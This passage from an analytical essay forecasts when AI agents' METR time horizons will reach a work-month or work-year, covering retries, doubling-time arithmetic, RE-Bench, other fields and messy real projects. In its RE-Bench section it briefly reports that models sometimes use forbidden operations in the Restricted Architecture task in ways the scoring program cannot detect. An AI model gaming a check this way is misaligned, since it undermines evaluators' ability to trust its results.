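But attempts by the same agent at the same task are far from independent. As GPT-5's results near its 50% horizon showed, an agent may always pass a third of the tasks and always fail another third, so retries can help only with the rest. If each attempt at those succeeds half the time, three attempts raise the share of completed tasks from 50% to about 63%, well short of the 87.5% that independent attempts would give. Further retries could not raise the share above two thirds, so they would never reach the 80% success rate that a stricter forecaster requires on tasks of this length.

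That ceiling is a little too low. METR makes only six to eight attempts at a task, and an agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt will fail all eight about 43% of the time. Agents would succeed at some tasks in the "always fails" group if given fifty attempts. A company could also give the second attempt to a different model, but the benefit is limited because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results.

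The other assumption, that success can be checked reliably, fits METR's tasks, which a program scores, and much software work. As one commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noted, users need a higher success rate when success is hard to verify, when failure does serious harm, or when the attempt uses a lot of resources whether or not it succeeds. The first two conditions are less of a problem for software, since engineers can often test it and keep backups.

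AI research often does worse. Suppose the agent in the study of near-duplicate documents reports after its month of work that removing them brings no benefit. That may be true, or the filter may have had a bug. Lee's point that people can disagree about whether finished work was done well applies here, because a competent study and a subtly broken one can produce the same report. Every failed attempt also uses the computing time for its training runs.

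Retries save labour only if checking is quick. If a check takes c hours and each attempt succeeds with probability p, a reviewer spends c/p hours on average before finding a success. At 50%, the reviewer saves time only if a check takes less than half as long as doing the work. For a project that would take a work-month (167 hours), a 40-hour check means an average of 80 hours of reviewing. At a success rate of 80%, the reviewing would take 50 hours, so higher reliability saves time even when retries work. If checking requires repeating the main experiments, retries might save no labour.

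Quick checks let errors through, and the share of accepted work that is wrong rises as the work gets harder. Suppose that a review accepts every correct report and one in five wrong ones. With three independent attempts at a 50% success rate, the company ends up with a correct report 78% of the time, a wrong one that passed review 16% of the time, and nothing 6% of the time. More attempts bring the chance of ending up with nothing towards zero, but one in six accepted reports is still wrong. If each attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, almost two thirds of the accepted reports are wrong.

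When an answer is hard to check, each attempt is probably also less likely to succeed. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for successful attempts) has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A manager who asked an agent three times whether to cancel the duplicates study might get two votes to stop and one to continue, and could find out which was right only by finishing the study.

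## From a doubling time to a date

Once a forecaster has chosen a target horizon and a success rate, the date follows from two more numbers: the best current model's horizon and the doubling time. With a present horizon h, a target horizon H and a doubling time D,

waiting time = D × log₂(H/h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and D is the time each one takes. A work-month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, so reaching it requires 3.38 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 13.5 months.

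The table applies the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, counting from its release in early April 2026 and taking its 50% horizon as 16 hours. A work-week is 40 hours and a work-year is 2,000. The 129-day row uses the newest doubling time for METR's TH1.1 tasks. Malo and colleagues fitted this doubling time in October 2026 to models released since 2023.

| Doubling time | Work-week (1.32 doublings) | Work-month (3.38 doublings) | Work-year (6.97 doublings) |
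|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 3.9 months: August 2026 | 9.9 months: February 2027 | 20.4 months: December 2027 |
| Four months | 5.3 months: September 2026 | 13.5 months: May 2027 | 27.9 months: August 2028 |
| 129 days | 5.6 months: September 2026 | 14.3 months: June 2027 | 29.5 months: September 2028 |
| Seven months | 9.3 months: January 2027 | 23.7 months: spring 2028 | 48.8 months: spring 2030 |

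METR can't use TH1.1 to check the work-week dates. Benjamin Todd estimates a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models of 2026. This fits the row for a four-month doubling time, where the horizon passes 30 hours in late July and 40 in September. But Todd inferred his estimate from a capability index, so the match only weakly supports those dates.

### How errors in the inputs move the date

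Halving the present horizon or doubling the target delays the forecast date by one doubling time, whether the target is a week or a year. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more for longer targets, because it recurs at every doubling. One extra month per doubling delays the date for a work-month horizon by 3.4 months and for a work-year horizon by seven months.

The present horizon is uncertain by much more than a factor of two. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a report by The Decoder, METR's 95% interval for Mythos is 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours. For a doubling time of four months, the next table shows how far this uncertainty and other changes move the date.

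| Change | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| Present horizon of 8 hours instead of 16 | 4 months later | 4 months later |
| Target twice as long | 4 months later | 4 months later |
| Present horizon of 8.5 hours (METR's lower limit) | 3.6 months later | 3.6 months later |
| Present horizon of 55 hours (METR's upper limit) | 7.1 months earlier | 7.1 months earlier |
| Horizons 28 to 47% longer, from counting failed human attempts | 1.4 to 2.2 months earlier | 1.4 to 2.2 months earlier |
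| 80% success instead of 50% | 9.5 months later | 9.5 months later |
| Doubling time of five months | 3.4 months later | 7 months later |
| Doubling time of seven months | 10.2 months later | 20.9 months later |

The figures for failed attempts come from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, converted into months. In that reanalysis, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. At this pace, such a change shifts the forecast date for a work-month horizon by less than a month and a half, and for a work-year horizon by less than three months.

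For a work-month, uncertainty about models' current time horizons affects the forecast date about as much as uncertainty about how fast they improve. METR's interval for Mythos gives dates spanning almost 11 months, while changing the doubling time from 89 days to seven months moves the date by 14 months. For a work-year, the interval still spans 11 months, but the same change in doubling time moves the date by 28 months.

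The table treats the errors as separate, but an error in the newest model's horizon often affects the doubling time as well. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 16 hours for Mythos, doubling every 138 days. At that pace, it would reach a work-month in about 15 months. If the true horizon of Mythos was eight hours, there was one fewer doubling over the same period, so the doubling time was 158 days and reaching a work-month would take almost 23 months. The error shifts the date by over seven months, compared with four and a half if the doubling time had stayed at 138 days. A line fitted to many models is less sensitive to such an error than a line through two, but the newest model still affects both the forecast's starting point and the slope.

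New releases also make the forecast unstable. Lee points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. At a four-month doubling time, that gain should have taken four months, so a forecaster who updated from one model to the other would have moved the date two months earlier. If no company had released a better model in those two months, the date would have moved two months later.

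### Which models set the pace

The doubling time depends on which models are included in the fit. *METR Time Horizons* gives about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and about three months for those from 2025 alone, compared with the original estimate of seven months. Drawing a line through only two models, always with Mythos as the later one, shows how much the choice of the earlier model matters.

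| First model | Its 50% horizon | Doubling time up to Mythos | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 2 seconds | 176 days | 20 months | 40 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 138 days | 15 months | 32 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 102 days | 11 months | 23 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 85 days | 9 months | 19 months |

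Every row uses the same present horizon and the same targets. Moving the first model from 2019 to late 2025 halves the wait.

Fitting the trend over a long window averages out noise from individual models, but it mixes years of slow growth with years of fast growth. A short window describes the current pace but rests on very few models. Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models.

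The easy doublings that Fithian found between two and 30 minutes are a reason to prefer starting the trend line around 2025. A line that begins with Claude 3.7 Sonnet excludes them. It also gives an earlier date, although removing easy doublings might be expected to give a later one. However, a single noisy measurement at either end affects this shorter line more.

The window also affects the starting point. Forecasters usually extend a fitted line, and the newest model seldom lies exactly on it. With their 129-day doubling time, Malo and colleagues forecast a work-month horizon in September 2027, three months later than the 129-day row of the first table. Their date is later because their line stood at about 10 hours in April 2026, when METR measured Mythos at 16 hours or more. They left Mythos out of the fit because their data file puts it at 17.4 hours, and METR's rule is to exclude models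 with horizons above 16 hours. The rule makes sense because such measurements are unreliable, but excluding models for being strong tends to flatten the line and delay the date.

The effect is much larger for their fit to all models since 2019, which gives November 2028. Judging from the dates they publish, its doubling time is about six months. At that pace, horizons starting from 16 hours would reach a work-month around the end of 2027. The rest of the delay, almost a year, arises because the fitted line was at only about four hours in April 2026, two months after METR had measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A forecaster who expects growth to return to its long-run pace can reasonably use the long-run doubling time, but it is much harder to defend starting from a horizon that recent models have already passed.

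### Dates that forecasters have published

Several published forecasts give their inputs clearly enough to check against the formula. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) has the most prominent authors, a group of 22 that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. In it, Chan, Winter and colleagues write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

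| Forecast | Doubling time | Success rate | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 207 days | 50% | Work-month | Mid-2029 |
| Malo and colleagues, models since 2023 | 129 days | 50% | Work-week | December 2026 |
| The same fit | 129 days | 50% | Work-month | September 2027 |
| Malo and colleagues, models since 2019 | About 6 months | 50% | Work-week | November 2027 |
| The same fit | About 6 months | 50% | Work-month | November 2028 |
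| Malo and colleagues, both fits | Not given | 80% | Work-month | September 2028 to August 2030 |
| Both fits | Not given | 80% | Work-year | January 2030 to August 2032 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 3.5 months | 50% | Six months of work | Early 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | About 3 months | Not given | Several months of work | By mid-2028 |

The oldest forecast in the table now looks too late, and its doubling time is only part of the reason. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 for reaching a work-month, but from 16 hours in April 2026, even seven-month doublings get there in the spring of 2028. Most of the difference comes from how far models rose above the 2025 trend in a single year. That trend stood at about one hour when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so at its own pace it would have reached only three or four hours a year later. If the true horizon of Mythos was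 at the bottom of METR's interval, the seven-month pace gives October 2028, just inside the old range.

Malo and colleagues asked when firms might start building their own software, and they stress that their dates extend a benchmark trend and do not predict what customers will do. For research automation, the 80% dates are probably more useful, since a company that can't easily recognise a failed project needs a high success rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the work-month date by about a year on the faster fit and by 21 months on the slower one. Their text doesn't give a 50% date for a work-year, but a work-year is 3.6 doublings longer than a work-month, which puts the date around the end of 2028 on the faster fit.

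*METR Time Horizons* made its forecast before the strongest models of 2026 came out, so their results partly test it. It estimated that horizons would reach about six months of work in early 2028 if the pace of early 2026 lasted, which it doubted, and that horizons that long would probably be enough for AI companies to double the speed of their research. Doubling every three and a half months from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025 does give a little over 900 hours by early 2028, and starting from Mythos gives nearly the same result.

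Chan and colleagues base their date on METR's trend since 2024, according to a note in the paper. The date leaves a lot of room for the trend to slow. With a doubling every three months, the time horizon would double nine times between April 2026 and mid-2028, rising from 16 hours to about 8,200, or four years of work. If the "several months" in their note means three work-months, the doubling time could be as long as 5.4 months and the forecast would still come true on METR's tasks. The bigger risk to the forecast is that the main text is about research projects, while the note is about tasks that take a human expert several months. The trend by itself supports only the claim about tasks.

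All these dates refer to a model's announcement, because METR plots models by announcement date. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies use their systems internally before announcing them. The companies' own research may therefore change some months before the date on the chart.

### Forecasts that need more than the trend

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also depend on time horizons, though the formula can't reproduce them. In the group's model, the horizon determines when the automated coder arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his required horizon from three work-years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings. At a constant four months per doubling, that would bring the date forward by a little over six months. But the model also allows each doubling to take less time than the one before. The last doublings are then the quickest, so removing them changes the date less. If each doubling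 takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the same change brings the date forward by only about three months.

In February 2026, a METR researcher published a timelines model that forecasts the share of AI research that is automated. METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The forecast share reaches 99% around 2032. A forecaster using this model does not have to choose a target time horizon and estimate when models will reach it.

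The date formula would need an unreasonably long target to match this result. If the horizon doubles every four months, a wait from April 2026 until 2032 implies a target of more than a thousand years of human work. A forecaster can accept that models will reach a work-month horizon in 2027 and still not expect near-full automation until five years later, because some of the remaining research work may have little to do with task length.

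### Why the published intervals are too narrow

Malo and colleagues give a 90% interval of April 2027 to February 2028 for their work-month date. Their choice to fit models since 2023 shifts the date by more than the interval's ten-month width. Fitting models since 2019 instead moves it to November 2028, nine months past the end of the interval.

Their bootstrap resampled only the list of models, so it shows how much the answer depends on which models were included. As they acknowledge, it leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. It also treats the models as independent observations, but companies build new models on the methods and data of earlier ones, so the list contains less information about the trend than the same number of unrelated models would.

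Kwa and colleagues were more thorough. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the models, tried ten combinations of weighting and regularization (the penalty on steep curves), and multiplied every task's length by a random factor to simulate errors in the human times. The resulting 80% interval was about two years wide. They thought growth was unlikely to be much slower than one doubling every eight months.

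But an error shared by all 170 task lengths doesn't cancel out the way random errors largely do. If METR's human testers were all too slow by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, every resampled dataset contains the same bias, so the bootstrap can't detect it.

The regularization test had a similar gap, since a sensitivity analysis covers only the alternatives that researchers think to include. Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty between 0.01 and 0.2 but did not test zero. A year later, METR decided that there should have been no penalty. The correction was small in this case.

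Both teams also extrapolated in a straight line. The slope varied slightly between resampled datasets, but they extended each one unchanged to a work-month of 167 hours, far beyond the longest tasks with measured human times. Fithian found the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes only because the data covered that range, and nobody yet knows whether there is another between 30 and 167 hours. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as task suites grow to include longer tasks, so that readers can see where the fit departs from the data.

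A backtest by Malo and colleagues gives some idea of how large the missing uncertainty is. They fitted a trend to only the leading models of 2023 and 2024 and compared it with the eight leading models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6, or 1.85 doublings. The trend doubled roughly every six months, so a forecaster using it would have dated the newer models' horizons 10 or 11 months too late. Eight misses in the same direction are consistent with a change of pace, but they are not independent, since one speedup would cause them all.

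More extreme inputs to the formula give a wider range. The horizon reaches a work-month in late August 2026 with the upper limit for Mythos, 55 hours, and 89-day doublings, and in October 2028 with the lower limit, 8.5 hours, and seven-month doublings. This range of about two years reflects only uncertainty about the present horizon and the past pace. It doesn't account for future changes in the trend or the difference between METR's tasks and real work.

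## Machine-learning research tasks compared with other kinds of work

Software tasks make up most of the suite behind METR's trend, so the dates above apply mainly to software. Building AI also involves choosing how to train a model, running the training and finding out why a result is poor. Agents' horizon for that work might be shorter or longer than for software, and might double at a different pace. The direct evidence is a handful of machine-learning tasks. There is also indirect evidence from comparing horizons across other fields, such as mathematics contests and driving.

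### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that METR published in 2024, is the part of METR's suite closest to the work of building AI. In each problem, called an environment, the person or agent tries to get the best result they can in the time allowed. Kwa and colleagues list the environments with their scoring rules.

| Environment | Task | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
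| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing what it does | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast graphics-processor program that computes running totals | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a model whose embeddings are scrambled | Loss on web text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Choose the best settings for a large training run, using only much smaller runs | Loss, plus the error in the predicted loss |
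| Restricted Architecture | Build a text model without division or exponentiation | Loss on web text |
| Finetune GPT-2 | Turn GPT-2 into a chatbot | Comparisons won against two other versions, with another model as judge |
| Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the Rust language | Share of 175 problems solved |

Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. For Fix Embedding and Restricted Architecture, the score is the logarithm of the amount by which the loss exceeds 1.5. Reducing the loss from 3.5 to 2.5 counts the same as reducing it from 2.5 to 2.0, because each halves that amount. Running times are also scored on a logarithmic scale.

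The scaling-law problem is the most like research. The large run uses 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, and each experiment has to use less than a fiftieth of that. The agent must decide which small runs to do, find a pattern in them and extend it to a scale it can't test. In most of the other environments, the agent can check whether a change has helped.

The human experts came from the same pool as METR's other baseliners but had different instructions. They had eight hours to get the highest score they could, with no target. They could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and made the agents look weaker.

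In 2024, METR compared agents with experts given equal time. The agents scored higher on short time budgets, but the experts gained more from additional hours and did better on long ones. A plausible reason is that an agent can write and test its first improvements while a person is still reading the code, but then runs out of good ideas sooner. The scores are out of date because they come from 2024 models, but the pattern still gives forecasters reason to be cautious, since a lead over people in the first few hours is weak evidence of how agents would do on a month of work.

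### Results from 2026

Models have since become very good at some of this work. Anthropic has its models speed up code that trains a model, a task much like the first one in the table. The speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

Research engineering also appears to be a relative strength of recent models in METR's data. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's results on RE-Bench raise its overall horizon by about three quarters of a doubling, which equals three months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A forecast based only on software tasks would therefore give slightly late dates for this kind of work.

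But making a program faster is an unusually convenient kind of research, because the goal is a number and an experiment takes minutes. Agents' success rates differ widely across the work of an AI company. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing the software that runs finished models. These rates aren't horizons, because the tasks in each category may differ in length. Still, the lowest rate is for a kind of engineering, so the work doesn't divide simply into engineering that agents can do and research that they can't.

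Newer benchmarks cover other parts of the job. *ARE-bench* (2026) tests agents in the sessions and workspaces of real researchers, and *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests whether AI can reproduce published science across disciplines. Reproducing a paper is easier to judge than new research because the paper fixes the question and reports a result to compare with, but it doesn't test whether an agent can choose a research question.

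### Where to put the pass mark

METR's method scores every attempt as a pass or a fail, so a 52-fold speed-up can't be scored until someone chooses a pass mark. Suppose Anthropic's two figures are treated as single attempts. With a pass mark of a twofold speed-up, the 2025 and 2026 models both pass, and the task shows no progress. With a tenfold mark, only the 2026 model passes, and with a hundredfold mark, both fail.

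Raising a task's pass mark also makes the task longer, since people need more time to reach a higher score. RE-Bench's pass mark is the experts' average score after eight hours, so its problems count as eight-hour tasks. METR could have used the experts' average after two hours and called the same problems two-hour tasks. Neither choice is more correct, but a forecaster who combined the two-hour mark with the eight-hour length would greatly overstate the agents' horizon.

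Because the passing mark is an average, roughly half of the experts miss it even after eight hours. An agent that passes half the time has therefore done about as well as a typical expert with a working day. This is closer to Ngo's comparison of AI with people who have limited time than to finishing a well-defined job.

Whether an agent matches the average expert also depends on how the average is calculated. If three experts make a program 2, 2 and 16 times faster, their ordinary average speed-up is 6.7, but averaging on a logarithmic scale like RE-Bench's gives 4. An agent that makes the program five times faster would beat the logarithmic average but not the ordinary one.

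One alternative to a single pass mark is to estimate how long a person would need to match each model's score. The estimate depends heavily on how human scores improve with time. If a person's speed-up after T hours is proportional to T^b, the time they need to reach a speed-up of s is proportional to s^(1/b). An increase in speed-up from 3 to 52 is a 17-fold improvement.

- If b is 1, the equivalent human time also grows 17-fold, or about four doublings in 11 months.
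- If b is one half, so that doubling the speed-up takes four times as long, the equivalent human time grows 300-fold, or about eight doublings.

The same two results could mean a doubling every 2.7 months or every 1.3 months. If people run out of ideas at a 20-fold speed-up, no amount of human time would produce a 52-fold one, so the method gives no time horizon for that result.

These problems have probably had little effect on METR's overall trend, because RE-Bench is a small part of the suite. When Kwa and colleagues used continuous scores instead of passes and failures, OpenAI's o3 still lay above the long-run trend. They also found that models sometimes use forbidden operations in the Restricted Architecture task in ways the scoring program can't detect, but judged that this doesn't meaningfully affect the results.

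Estimating a time horizon for machine-learning research alone is much harder. All seven RE-Bench problems have the same length, so they can't show how an agent's success rate falls as research tasks get longer. A forecaster who fitted METR's curve to them would have to take its slope from other kinds of work.

### Nine benchmarks from other fields

The time-horizon trend varies between fields, and the size of that variation gives some idea of how far AI research might depart from the trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared fields using nine existing benchmarks, with almost no new experiments. METR selected benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and for which many leading models had public scores.

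The human times are much rougher than those in METR's own suite. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, he estimated typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his memory of solving similar ones while preparing for job interviews. For OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer through its screen, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations.

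METR also increased the lengths it assigned to some tasks to account for people who failed at them. The adjusted length is the expected total time spent if people attempted the task in turn until someone succeeded. People complete about 72% of OSWorld tasks, so METR divided the demonstration times by 0.72, which lengthens them by 38%. It didn't adjust its own suite this way, so its software horizons may be somewhat too short compared with the others.

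Multiple-choice tests need another correction, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. METR added a chance rate c to its formula. The usual way to do this is

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

With four possible answers, c is 0.25. The success rate on questions as long as the horizon h is then 62.5%, because the model solves half of them and gets a quarter of the rest right by chance.

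Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage per model, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon h and the slope β. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and solved for the horizon that gives the published score.

On a simplified benchmark with equal numbers of one-minute, ten-minute and 100-minute tasks, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of ten minutes whatever the slope, β, so assuming a slope is safe. For a model that scores 80%, the horizon is 100 minutes if β is 1 but about 270 minutes if β is 0.5. A wrong slope therefore distorts the estimates most for the strongest models, which determine the trend.

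When METR tested the shortcut on its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25% of those from the full method and always within a factor of two. The shortcut was less accurate on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than the assumed one. Given the high score of OpenAI's o4-mini there, it produced a far longer horizon than the detailed results supported.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon by mid-2025 | Doubling time |
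|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
| Science questions, mathematics and programming contests | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving, with Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

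The doubling time on METR's suite is in the middle of the range for intellectual tasks, so its fast trend isn't peculiar to the tasks METR chose. But the spread in doubling times, from two to six months, may come from errors in the estimated human times as much as from real differences. For models from 2024, for example, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on METR's suite and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repairs to open-source programs. They think this is partly because SWE-bench's annotators underestimated the times for the easiest repairs. That shortens the measured horizons of weak models and makes later progress look faster.

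Operating a computer was the clearest case of work on which agents' time horizons were shorter but grew at a similar rate. As Epoch AI pointed out in *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, people took a median of less than two minutes on OSWorld tasks, yet the best systems of the time completed only a little over 40% of them. Much of the difficulty lay in controlling the mouse. OSWorld's creators found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of the failures they sampled, even where the agent's plan was sound. METR thought inaccurate clicking might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents could read a website's underlying structure.

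For driving, METR started with the average distance a car travelled before a human had to take over. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, then multiplied by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to get a 50% horizon. This is Ord's constant-hazard model, in which a car that averages 100 minutes between failures has a 50% chance of driving for 69 minutes without one. The horizon doubled every 20 months, by far the slowest growth in the comparison, but this figure describes one company's product. METR thought that Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead.

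Time horizons are not useful for some kinds of work, such as answering questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because longer videos are barely harder. The time a short research judgment takes may be an equally poor guide to its difficulty.

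Benchmarks also over-represent fields where AI is improving quickly. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that people may build benchmarks for fields where AI is about to improve.

### Cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has estimated horizons for cybersecurity, a field closer to software. Its tasks require an agent to find and exploit security weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% horizons, using task lengths measured by timing experts for over a third of the tasks and estimated by experts for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

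In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, the figure the UK government gave when it announced the institute's first report on AI trends. This suggested that cyber skills were improving much more slowly than software skills. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's 80% horizons for software over a similar period.

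The 4.7-month figure does not depend on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But two models that AISI tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether the trend had become faster.

Like METR, AISI was running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. AISI keeps the limit because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit shortens the horizons and probably also slows their measured growth,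 since newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

AISI also tests models on longer sequences of dependent steps, using two simulated attacks on small corporate networks. A newer version of Mythos completed one, which has 32 steps, in six of ten attempts. It completed the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The networks were undefended, however, and AISI doesn't estimate time horizons from only two exercises.

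Cyber tasks resemble the easily scored part of AI research, because a break-in either works or fails. The similar doubling times make it more likely that the pace METR measured holds for easily scored technical work, but they provide little evidence about work that requires open-ended judgment.

### Horizons without written reasoning

Since late 2024, leading models have usually written long chains of reasoning before they answer or act. A June 2026 study estimated time horizons for models working without written reasoning and found doubling times between 246 and 387 days, depending on the category of task. At those rates, a horizon grows by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 in a year, compared with almost 7 at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

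This suggests that much of the recent pace comes from models using written reasoning well, although the comparison is rough because the tasks differ from METR's. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly reports that letting models generate intermediate steps has produced particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

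An agent doing research can reason in writing as much as its budget allows, so the slower doubling times are wrong for a direct forecast. They would matter if the gains from written reasoning ran out, because further growth would then have to come from what the models can do without it.

### Differences in level and in slope

The next table shows how long agents would take to reach a 50% horizon of a work-month or a work-year if AI research differed from METR's suite in the same way as each of these other kinds of work. Every row starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours, except the row for computer use, which starts from a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter. The doubling time is four months in rows where the pace is the same as on METR's suite.

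| Assumption about AI research | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| Same level and pace as METR's suite | 13.5 months | 28 months |
| AISI's cyber pace (4.7 months) | 16 months | 33 months |
| Computer use in 2025: 40 to 100 times shorter, same pace | 35 to 40 months | 49 to 54 months |
| Pace without written reasoning (246 to 387 days) | 27 to 43 months | 56 to 89 months |
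| Pace of Tesla's driving software (20 months) | 68 months | 139 months |

The gap in computer use was large, but it was a difference in level, so at a four-month doubling time it adds only 21 to 27 months to the wait. METR described computer use as about two years behind. The last two rows differ in growth rate. The slowest growth rate without written reasoning adds about two and a half years to the wait for a work-month horizon and five years to the wait for a work-year horizon.

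METR's trend is probably a fair guide to research engineering with a numerical score. Models seem slightly ahead of the trend on RE-Bench, and progress in cybersecurity and on intellectual benchmarks has been about as fast as the trend. The figure for driving is a poor analogy for AI research, though it shows that exponential growth can be slow.

Nobody has measured how fast time horizons are growing for the rest of AI research, and a complete project needs every part. METR argues that the date when AI research as a whole is automated will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. Suppose agents have a 16-hour horizon for coding that doubles every four months, and a four-hour horizon for diagnosing failed experiments that doubles every eight months. The coding horizon would reach one work-month in 13 or 14 months, but the diagnosis horizon would take 43 months. By then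 the coding horizon would be about 14 years of work, and a chart of coding tasks would not have shown the delay in diagnosis.

Diagnosis is only an example, but Bengio and colleagues list recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the tasks that leading systems still found hard in early 2026. A lagging skill might improve quickly once companies train for it. METR's comparison included too few fields with short horizons to show whether such fields usually catch up or stall.

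## Clean benchmark tasks and messy projects

Diagnosing a failed experiment is hard to use as a benchmark task because a program can't easily check whether a diagnosis is good. METR chose tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their suite is cleaner than real work and name five differences.

- Automatic scoring: the agent has to deliver its work in a form that a program can check, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and for judging what is worth doing.
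- No other agents: nobody works with the agent or competes against it.
- Few resource limits: hardly any of the software tasks require the agent to make good use of something scarce.
- Few costly mistakes: a single error seldom ruins the whole attempt. METR chose such tasks partly because timing people on less forgiving ones would cost more.
- A static environment: little changes unless the agent changes it.

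The differences are easier to see in one of the longest tasks in the suite, which Marcus and Davis describe. The agent has to write functions that process payments. The payments arrive at unpredictable times, from different time zones and in different currencies, and the functions have to catch duplicates using approximate matching rules. The specification is 3,000 words long, and people took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average to complete the task. It's demanding and has many edge cases, and Marcus and Davis praise its quality.

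METR's own work on time horizons is a good example of a real research project to compare it with.

| | Payment task | METR's time-horizon project |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | A program scores the finished functions | No program could tell METR whether its horizons were right, and a mistake in the curve fit went unnoticed for about a year |
| Other people | None | METR had to recruit baseliners, who often gave up, and needed AI companies to provide access to models |
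| Resources | Few limits | Each hour of a baseliner's time cost at least $50 |
| Mistakes | A bug costs some time to fix | A confusing task description can waste every paid attempt at that task |
| Environment | The specification stays the same | Companies released stronger models and withdrew older ones while METR was measuring |

The two also differ in who decides what to do. Someone wrote the 3,000 words before the baseliners started, so METR's 23 hours and 37 minutes don't include that work. Suppose an engineer needed 12 hours to write the specification and eight more to write the tests. An agent that then did the programming perfectly would save the company less than four hours compared with an engineer who wrote the functions without either.

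AI companies can avoid some of this work by reusing tests. Once a company has a program that measures how fast its training code runs, it can have agents work on that code every week. A company could also reorganise its research so that more of it resembles METR's tasks. This is probably the best argument for applying the trend to AI research despite the five differences. The argument is weaker for projects where the question is new each time, because someone then has to write a new specification and decide what counts as success.

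METR's choice of tasks may affect the measured pace as well. METR said in its January note that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years, although it tries to keep them fair. Suppose there are a hundred kinds of eight-hour work, and models will learn to do 30 of them in the next two years. If a benchmark developer guesses well and takes all its tasks from those 30, the success rate on the benchmark will rise from 0% to 100% while models learn less than a third of the work. METR's guesses are surely not that good, but any skill at guessing makes benchmark scores rise faster than models' ability to do the work that the benchmark represents.

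### What the messiness ratings found

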